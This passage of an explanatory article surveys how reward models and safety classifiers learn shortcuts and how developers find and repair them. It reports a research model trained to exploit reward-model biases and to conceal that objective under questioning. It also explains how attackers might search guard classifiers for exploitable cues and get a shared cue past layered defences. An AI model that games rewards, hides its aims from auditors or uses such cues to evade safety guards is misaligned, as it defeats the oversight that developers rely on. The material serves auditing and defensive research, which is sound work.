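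*BiasReducer* (2026) uses a similar tool on reward models to find which attributes, such as length or confidence, affect their scores. For each new dataset, it ranks the attributes by influence and adjusts only the reward model's last layer, which turns internal activity into a score. Averaged across five reward models, this improved results on three bias tests by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had less success searching for undesirable features that raised the reward, but they still consider the approach promising.

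A feature can be hard to interpret even when it clearly matters, so it is more useful to ask whether these methods help someone find a shortcut they don't already know about. Anthropic tested this directly.

### An auditing game with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, even when it makes no sense. Further training taught the model to exploit these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

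Three of the four teams found it. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and they used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. With so few teams, skill or luck could explain part of the difference. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents that described the biases in plain words. The comparisons used to train a real reward model contain no such descriptions.

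Few outsiders could build on the game until *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a version based on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data. The model was first trained on documents about reward-model biases, then to prefer answers that exploited them, and finally not to admit this under questioning. The second stage left out five of the biases, but the model exploited those too, apparently because it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than separate habits.

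Before the last stage, an automated interviewer could get the model to reveal its objective. Afterwards, the model almost never revealed it, even when the interviewer already knew it. Two less direct methods also failed: having the model write the user's side of the conversation, and asking it to complete a third-person description of "the assistant". In the original game, these methods had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively.

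Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model with a sparse autoencoder made for the original Llama 3.3. Among the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's replies, one became active whenever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding a needless decimal place or recommending a film. It also responded to the documents about the biases. In the original Llama, the feature mainly responded to chemistry and technology, including machine learning, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

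Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, tried another approach on the open model. They gave it and the original Llama the same ordinary web text, and compared how strongly each one expected every possible next token:

difference for token *v* = score of *v* in the fine-tuned model - score of *v* in the original model

The method lists the tokens whose scores increased most at each position in the text, then counts how often each token is listed. The suggested settings use the top 100 tokens at each of 30,000 positions. A token that appears often, even in unrelated text, is probably connected with the fine-tuning.

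The most frequent tokens were related to at least a third of the 52 biases. Versions of "AI" ranked highest, and "chocolate", "decimal", "population" and the names of several programming languages were also near the top. The results depended on the choice of text. Spanish text brought up colours, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and arithmetic problems brought up a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

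However, Kocher and colleagues already had a list of biases to match the tokens against. An auditor without such a list who saw "chocolate" would know to look at chocolate, but would still have to work out that the model was adding it to recipes to please a reward model. In tests on other fine-tuned models, an AI agent given the tokens identified the subject of the fine-tuning better than one without them. The researchers recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

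Diff Mining could also help with more ordinary problems. A developer could use it to compare a policy before and after training against a reward model. That comparison might have put "goblin" on a list of suspicious words long before users noticed it. Diff Mining would help less with triple spacing or a habit of accepting false premises, because these don't depend on a particular word.

### Can defenders find shortcuts first?

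Developers have the training data, the weights and as much time as they allow themselves before release. Outsiders can start when the system is available, and they need only one shortcut that works. Both can use published search methods, but the methods require different kinds of access:

| Method | Access needed | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Scores for chosen answers | Named attributes |
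| ARGO | Preferences between pairs of answers | A rubric |
| RewardExplainer | Scores for chosen answers | Reasons for individual preferences |
| Scoring every token | Scores for chosen answers | A ranking of words |
| Reward-guided search | Scores, and a policy trained on preferences | Examples of wrong scores |
| Autoencoders on preference data | The preference data | Features that go with chosen answers |
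| Diff Mining | Next-token scores for a model and its original | Words linked to the fine-tuning |

For a model with public weights, an outsider has almost everything in the second column. For a commercial reward model, they usually have nothing, because the company never lets users query it. Safety classifiers fall in between, since users can often tell whether a classifier blocked a request even if they never see its score. The evolutionary search could be adapted to use blocked-or-allowed verdicts, but it would need many more queries, and a company can watch for someone sending thousands of similar requests.

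A search that finds most shortcuts may still leave a classifier open to attack. Suppose a classifier has 50 exploitable shortcuts, and its developer has a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one. On average, five remain, and the chance of having found all 50 is only 0.5%. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each remaining shortcut, the attacker has about a 39% chance of finding at least one. Raising the developer's chance of fixing each shortcut to 99% lowers the attacker's chance of finding at least one to about 5%.

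This assumes the two searches are independent, which is probably too pessimistic when both sides use the same tools. An attacker who runs a public method after the developer has run it will mostly rediscover shortcuts the developer has already fixed. Running every published method before release and fixing the shortcuts they find is worthwhile even if none is thorough, because it removes what a casual attacker would find. It offers much less protection against someone with a new method or a larger budget. A developer who releases a model's weights also cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded.

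Training a policy against a reward model is the most persistent way to search for the model's shortcuts. The policy receives a score for every answer it writes and may write millions over a long run, whereas Wang and colleagues tested 320 attributes on each topic. Zhao, Liu and colleagues came across the near-empty answers in such a run. Unlike with an attacker's search, the developer can read all the answers and stop at any time. A short trial run against a new reward model, followed by a comparison of the policy's answers before and after, may be the best way to find the shortcuts that training would exploit.

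## Removing shortcuts, and how a repair can create a new one

Once developers find a shortcut, they can change the training data, the training method, the finished model or the way they define the reward. Repairs of all four kinds have worked in tests. But a model that can no longer use one cue may rely more on another, and the test that confirmed the repair may not reveal this.

### Putting the same words on both sides of the label

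If alarming words appear mostly in harmful prompts, the most direct repair is to add harmless prompts containing the same words to the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two small guard models that the company Astroware AI trained this way and released in July 2026. The company wrote safety rules with 2,940 narrow categories and had language models generate prompts from them. For every harmful category, it also generated harmless counterparts that kept the topic and much of the vocabulary but changed the purpose. A request for help with arson might have a counterpart about how fire investigators recognise arson.

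The counterparts used nine kinds of legitimate purpose, such as law, history and journalism, so a model could have learned to treat a scholarly framing as proof of safety. To prevent this, the developers added roleplay, claims of authority and educational pretexts to harmful and harmless prompts alike. They also kept both halves of each pair together when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise, a model could have scored well on the test just by recognising topics from training.

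The finished dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, 35% of them harmful. On seven public test sets, the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter model had an average F1 score of 90.9, compared with 87.0 for the best of eight rival guards. It missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The developers reviewed a sample of errors from their tests and judged that 77% of the prompts that were labelled harmful but passed by the guard were actually harmless, such as a request for a joke about men. However, they used their own rules, which the guard had also learned from.

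The developers did not compare the guard with an otherwise identical one trained without the pairs, so it is unclear how much of this performance comes from them. The synthetic prompts also imitated examples from several public datasets, including WildGuard's and ToxicChat's training data. The guard's largest leads over its rivals were on the test sets from those two sources, so training on similar prompts may explain part of those leads.

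The developers created a new shortcut in an early version by translating only harmful prompts into other languages, so the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated the harmless counterparts too, but adding too many of these made the guard miss more harmful prompts in English, so they had to limit the number.

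The repair is still incomplete. The table shows how often the two released models flagged harmless prompts in different groups of languages.

| Languages | Harmful share of training prompts | False alarms, 0.8 billion parameters | False alarms, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| European, Turkish and Hebrew | 26.7% | 16.2% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 27.7% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
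| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 52.6% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 60.7% |

The developers partly blame a shortage of harmful training examples in the last two groups. The other three groups had an even smaller share of harmful examples yet far fewer false alarms, so something else must be involved.

### Giving more weight to the exceptions

Developers can also keep the data and change what training tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can neglect a small group of examples that contradict a shortcut. *Group-robust optimization*, which Sagawa and colleagues applied to large neural networks in 2020, instead minimises

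the highest average loss in any group

where a group might be all harmless prompts with alarming words. Suppose such prompts make up 10% of the harmless ones. One classifier wrongly flags 40% of them and 2% of the rest, for an average of 5.8%. Another flags 12% and 6%, for an average of 6.6%. By the average, the classifier that relies on alarming words is better. By the worst group, it is much worse.

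Sagawa and colleagues found that this change alone often does little for large networks. A network that can memorise every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so focusing on the worst group has little effect. They got good results by also limiting memorisation, for example by stopping training early.

The method assumes that developers already know the cue and have labelled which training examples contain it. *Just Train Twice*, which Liu and colleagues published in 2021, needs much less labelling. It trains a model briefly, collects the examples that the model gets wrong, and trains a new model that gives those examples extra weight. This approach assumes that the mistakes are mostly examples where the shortcut fails. If many are mislabelled, the new model will learn the wrong labels more thoroughly. Developers still need a small validation set with labelled groups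 to choose the settings.

Neither method can give weight to examples that the dataset lacks. WildGuardMix contains no harmful responses labelled as refusals, so reweighting it could not teach a guard that a refusal phrase can precede dangerous instructions. Fomin tested classifiers on datasets missing from their training data, and reweighting was among the fixes that failed to close the gap.

### Removing a direction from a reward model

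Retraining a large model is expensive, so some researchers edit the finished model, as Feng and colleagues did when they switched off the parts of guard models that responded to refusal phrases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose an edit for reward models called *mechanistic reward shaping*. They collect pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length, and average the model's internal activity for each kind. The difference between the averages gives a direction *p*, scaled to length 1. They then remove that direction from the activity *h* before the model calculates a reward:

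edited *h* = *h* - *α* · (*p* · *h*) · *p*

When *α* is 1, the edit removes the direction completely. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), the edited activity is (0, 4).

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa. They found five biases, and the edit reduced three of them.

| Bias | Size before the edit | Effect of removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
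| Length | The older model favoured long correct answers, while newer ones penalised them | Smaller gaps between long and short answers |
| Expressed uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer sounded unsure | Smaller in all five models |
| Position of an answer in a list | Differences of 2% to 28% between positions | Smaller in three models |
| Agreement with the user | Models preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, on questions they could otherwise judge correctly | Less harmful agreement only at the cost of helpful agreement or other abilities |
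| Similarity to a particular chatbot's style | Correlations with reward of about 0.1 on average and up to 0.4 | Resistant to linear correction |

Agreement with the user is hard to remove as a shortcut because users are often right. The direction that represents agreement overlaps with information the reward model uses to judge correctly, so deleting it also damages good judgments.

Repairs for length bias can also go too far. Developers of the newer reward models curated their data to stop the models from favouring long answers. Fein and colleagues found that this can produce the opposite bias, in which a model prefers a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

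An edit's effect also depends on its strength and on the model. An ideal reward model would prefer confident statements when an answer is right and cautious ones when it is wrong. In one Qwen-based model, removing the confidence directions at full strength raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39, but at one and a half times that strength the correlation was only 0.01. In a Llama-based model, the full-strength edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

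### Corrections that swap one preference for another

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compares corrections on a benchmark where the better answer is sometimes elaborately formatted and sometimes plain. The table shows the accuracy of FsfairX, a Llama-based reward model.

| Correction | Better answer is elaborate | Better answer is plain | Overall |
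|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for length | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Subtracting the estimated effect of length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neuron edit | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length left overall accuracy unchanged and only replaced a preference for elaborate answers with a preference for plain ones. The neuron edit, Shinoda and colleagues' own method, finds neurons whose activity tracks five features, including length, bold text and exclamation marks, and fixes each neuron's activity at its median value. It avoided the trade-off in this test mainly by changing very little, although it helped more in some other tests.

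Paragraph breaks were one of the features the neuron edit was meant to neutralise, but on another benchmark both edited reward models became slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs. Shinoda and colleagues suspect that the five corrections interfered with each other.

*BiasReducer* can choose different corrections for each dataset without data on which answers people preferred. It sets each edit to the strength that changes rewards most without reducing accuracy on ordinary comparisons by more than a set amount. Its largest average improvement was on a test where style conflicts with people's choices, but accuracy there rose only from 33% to 51%, about the same as guessing.

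### Causal reward models

Another approach builds the separation between substance and style into the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide the model's representation of an answer into two parts and calculate the reward from only one, which they call causal. They train a second predictor to predict people's preferences from the other part, and train the representation to make that predictor fail. They report better reward models and policies in mathematics and dialogue, with less sensitivity to length and sycophancy.

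This method doesn't require a list of biases, but it may sort features incorrectly. If raters chose longer answers more often, length helps predict their choices, so training may keep it in the "causal" part.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, avoid this problem by naming the bias in advance. They train the reward model to maximise

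information about the answers - *λ* · information about the named bias

where both terms concern how much the model's preferences reveal, and *λ* sets the strength of the correction. Information in this sense includes curved relationships that an ordinary correlation would miss, such as a preference for medium-length answers. The method worked for length, sycophancy and formatting, but it can do nothing about a bias that nobody has named.

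### Rewards written as a list of criteria

A developer can also make the reward easier to inspect. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty. They used 89 of them in experiments. A language model scores each answer on every criterion, and the reward is

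reward = Σ weight · score

The researchers estimated the starting weights from rankings by the models they planned to train. A Gemma model's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution discourages it. The researchers could change this weight because it was a single number, whereas in an ordinary reward model the preference would have been hidden among billions of parameters.

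The grader scores sycophancy by comparing an answer with new answers to the same prompt after the user's opinion is removed from it. Gaebler and colleagues increased the penalty for sycophancy and fine-tuned three models on the answers that the new reward ranked highest. The models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user had said they liked it, even for kinds of text absent from the training data.

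*Sign constraints* can prevent such errors from the start by requiring the weight of every desirable behaviour to be zero or positive and the weight of every undesirable one to be zero or negative. Within those limits, the data still determine how much each behaviour matters. Results with these constraints were similar.

In another experiment, Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models became more biased as the researchers altered more labels, while those trained with criteria changed little, with or without sign constraints. The criteria could record that an answer treated men and women differently but not which group it favoured, so the reward could not easily represent a stereotype.

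The developer cannot control behaviours missing from the list, and a policy could still exploit one that correlates with something on the list. These experiments were also a mild test, because the researchers chose the best answers from a fixed collection and the policies could not search for new ones that would exploit the criteria.

### How removing one bias can strengthen another

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why a correction can do what it was designed to do and still make a policy worse. Suppose a reward model adds up scores for quality, length and confidence, but the developer cares only about quality.

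| Answer | Quality | Length | Confidence | Reward | Reward without length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At first, the long answer B wins. After the developer notices the preference for length and removes it, the overconfident answer C wins, and the quality of the winning answer falls from 2 to 1. The reward for confidence has not changed, but before the repair, the reward for length kept C from winning.

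A policy that still varies its answers shows the same shift. If it starts out equally likely to give each answer and *β* is 0.5, then under the formula for the ideal policy it gives B 84% of the time before the repair and C 58% of the time after it. The average length score falls from 1.27 to 0.32, as the developer wanted, but the average confidence score rises from 0.17 to 0.86 and average quality falls from 1.89 to 1.42.

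Removing confidence as well would put C last, but only a developer who had thought to check confidence would do so.

Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. In their general version, the developer has a fixed collection of answers, the *audit set*, and finds the weighted sum of features that best matches the rewards in it. The weight *g* measures the reward model's reliance on length. The repair, a kind of projection, subtracts that contribution:

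edited reward = reward - *g* · length

On the audit set, the edited reward's reliance on length is exactly zero, and its reliance on every other feature is unchanged. The edited reward will therefore always pass an audit for length bias on this set. However, the policy generates its own answers, and their mix of features can differ from the audit set's.

The researchers classify repairs by comparing policies trained before and after them.

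| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection has two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case a weaker correction will help. Or the feature may have carried useful information, as agreement with the user does, in which case changing the correction's strength generally won't solve the problem. A repair may change category if the developer estimates *g* from a different audit set.

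### Why a fixed audit set cannot tell success from failure

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on the audit set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. They construct four cases, one for each outcome, that have the same reward model, repair and audit set and differ only in the original chatbot.

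Adding an answer D to the example above shows how this can happen. D has a quality of 3 and scores 0 for length and confidence, so its reward is 3. The audit set contains all four answers. One chatbot writes A, B or D, but never C. After the repair, its best-scoring answer changes from B to D, and quality rises from 2 to 3. Another chatbot writes A, B or C, but never D, so its best-scoring answer changes from B to C, and quality falls from 2 to 1. Every audit score is the same for both chatbots because the audit doesn't take into account which answers each one writes.

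Many benchmarks also don't detect changes in the scale of the rewards, because they only check whether the reward model ranks the better answer first. Removing a feature usually changes this scale. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the rankings unchanged, but it affects training as much as halving *β* would, and can turn a mild preference into a dominant one.

The proof shows that audit scores can mislead, but it doesn't show how often they do. It also assumes that the audit answers come from a source other than the chatbot the developer will train. This is normal for public benchmarks, but a developer could avoid it by auditing the chatbot's own answers.

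### A length penalty that made a chatbot overconfident

To test whether substitution happens in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama chatbots with 3 billion parameters against a leading reward model. They trained four chatbots at each of three length penalties, which subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. The table compares the results for no penalty and the largest penalty.

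| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the chatbots more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Training without a penalty changed neither their confidence nor their trivia accuracy. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same even with the penalty, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the damage.

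Confidence probably rose because the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and which reward models already tend to score lower. But it rose by only 0.04, while trivia accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, and some of that loss may come from the pressure to be brief rather than the shift towards confidence. The penalty was also fixed, not based on an estimate of how much the reward model overvalued length, so the experiment may combine substitution with overcorrection.

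Eight models wrote 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The sycophantic answers, which took the person's side, were about 125 characters shorter on average than the others. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

Image classifiers had already shown a similar pattern. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues used pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object helped to predict the type of car. Methods that reduced a classifier's reliance on one cue often increased its reliance on the other. This study and the chatbot experiment both suggest that developers should look for several shortcuts at once, because the one they have found may be hiding others.

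### Testing a repair on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published correction that subtracts the estimated effect of length from the reward. Across prompts, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the four newer reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. In three of them, this negative correlation was stronger than the original correlation. When they used the corrected rewards to pick the best of many answers to school arithmetic questions, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points with one reward model.

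They then surveyed 30 published works on reducing reward biases. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two where they found this themselves. Another 12 measured policies and reported better quality, but did not check enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's true quality changed. None of the 30 reported enough evidence to show a clean success.

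The proposed test has four parts:

1. Use the reward model before and after the repair to train a policy, or to choose the best of several answers from it.
2. Measure the quality of the resulting answers, along with at least their length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how much the repair changed the scale of the rewards.
4. Repeat the test with at least two original chatbots from different model families.

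The researchers prove that comparing policies in this way can distinguish the outcomes in the table if the auditor can measure true quality and has listed all the unwanted features. In practice, the test can rule out substitution only among the features someone measured. It also compares averages, so it could miss a policy that becomes overconfident on some questions and too cautious on others.

"BiasReducer" includes part of this test. It trained one chatbot with the original reward model and another with the edited version, then had a separate AI model judge their answers.

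| Chatbot and reward | Quality (out of 10) | Unnecessary length | Sycophancy | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

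The edited reward produced shorter and less sycophantic answers without a meaningful loss of quality. This result is much better evidence than accuracy on a fixed benchmark, but the comparison doesn't cover confidence, the feature that changed in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment.

### Adversarial training and repeated red-teaming

In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs that fool the current model, label them correctly, add them to the training data and train again. In red-teaming, people or other models do the searching. Both methods can find cues that nobody listed in advance, and they concentrate new training data where the model is weakest. Developers repaired the early spam filters this way, by retraining them on disguised messages.

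A score on a fixed set of attacks exaggerates the benefit of a repair. Suppose a classifier has 20 exploitable cues, and a red team finds eight of them. If the developers retrain the classifier on those eight and test it on new examples of the same eight, it may catch every attack in the test even though attackers can still use the other 12. This helps explain why adaptive attacks have defeated so many published defences.

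It is more informative to start a new search after each round and record how much effort it takes to find the next failure. If the first search needed 100 attempts per failure and the latest needs 10,000, the model has become harder to fool, at least for that kind of search. HaloGuard's developers plan to publish a curve of this effort for successive versions of their guard, but have not yet run their red-teaming long enough.

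Adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2019 proof by Tsipras and colleagues about a simple classification task with one robust feature that is right most of the time and many fragile features that together are almost always right. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the robust feature, so it resists manipulation but makes more mistakes on unmanipulated inputs. More training data cannot eliminate these extra mistakes.

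### When layers of defence fail together

Because no single repair is complete, developers often combine defences, such as a guard for prompts, refusal training and a guard for responses. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, 1% get past both.

Two layers that learned the same shortcut are unlikely to make independent mistakes. Suppose 5% of harmful requests contain a cue that fools both layers, and each layer independently misses about 5.3% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 10% of harmful requests overall, and about 5.3% get past both, compared with 1% if all their mistakes were independent. An attacker who knows the cue can add it to every request and get past both layers each time.

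Two guards trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Astroware AI suggests screening every request with its smaller guard and sending uncertain cases to its larger one. Both were trained on the same 1.2 million examples, and both raise the most false alarms in Indic and Southeast Asian languages. In Indic languages, they would both flag 42% of harmless prompts if their errors were independent, and up to 61% if their errors overlapped as much as possible. The larger guard is therefore a poor check on the smaller one's mistakes in these languages.

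Buying guards from different companies may not solve the problem. HaloGuard's developers used 49,550 examples from WildGuard's data, so the two guards could share some shortcuts. Even models with no data in common can learn the same shortcut if language models with similar writing styles generated their examples.

Layers are more likely to fail independently if they examine different things. A guard that sees only the response cannot react to misleading words in the prompt, and a limit on which tools an agent may use doesn't depend on wording. Developers can check how much protection a combination provides by running the same attacks against all the layers and measuring the fraction that get past every one. If that fraction is much higher than the product of the individual miss rates, the layers share a weakness, and the attacks that got through are the best place to look for it.
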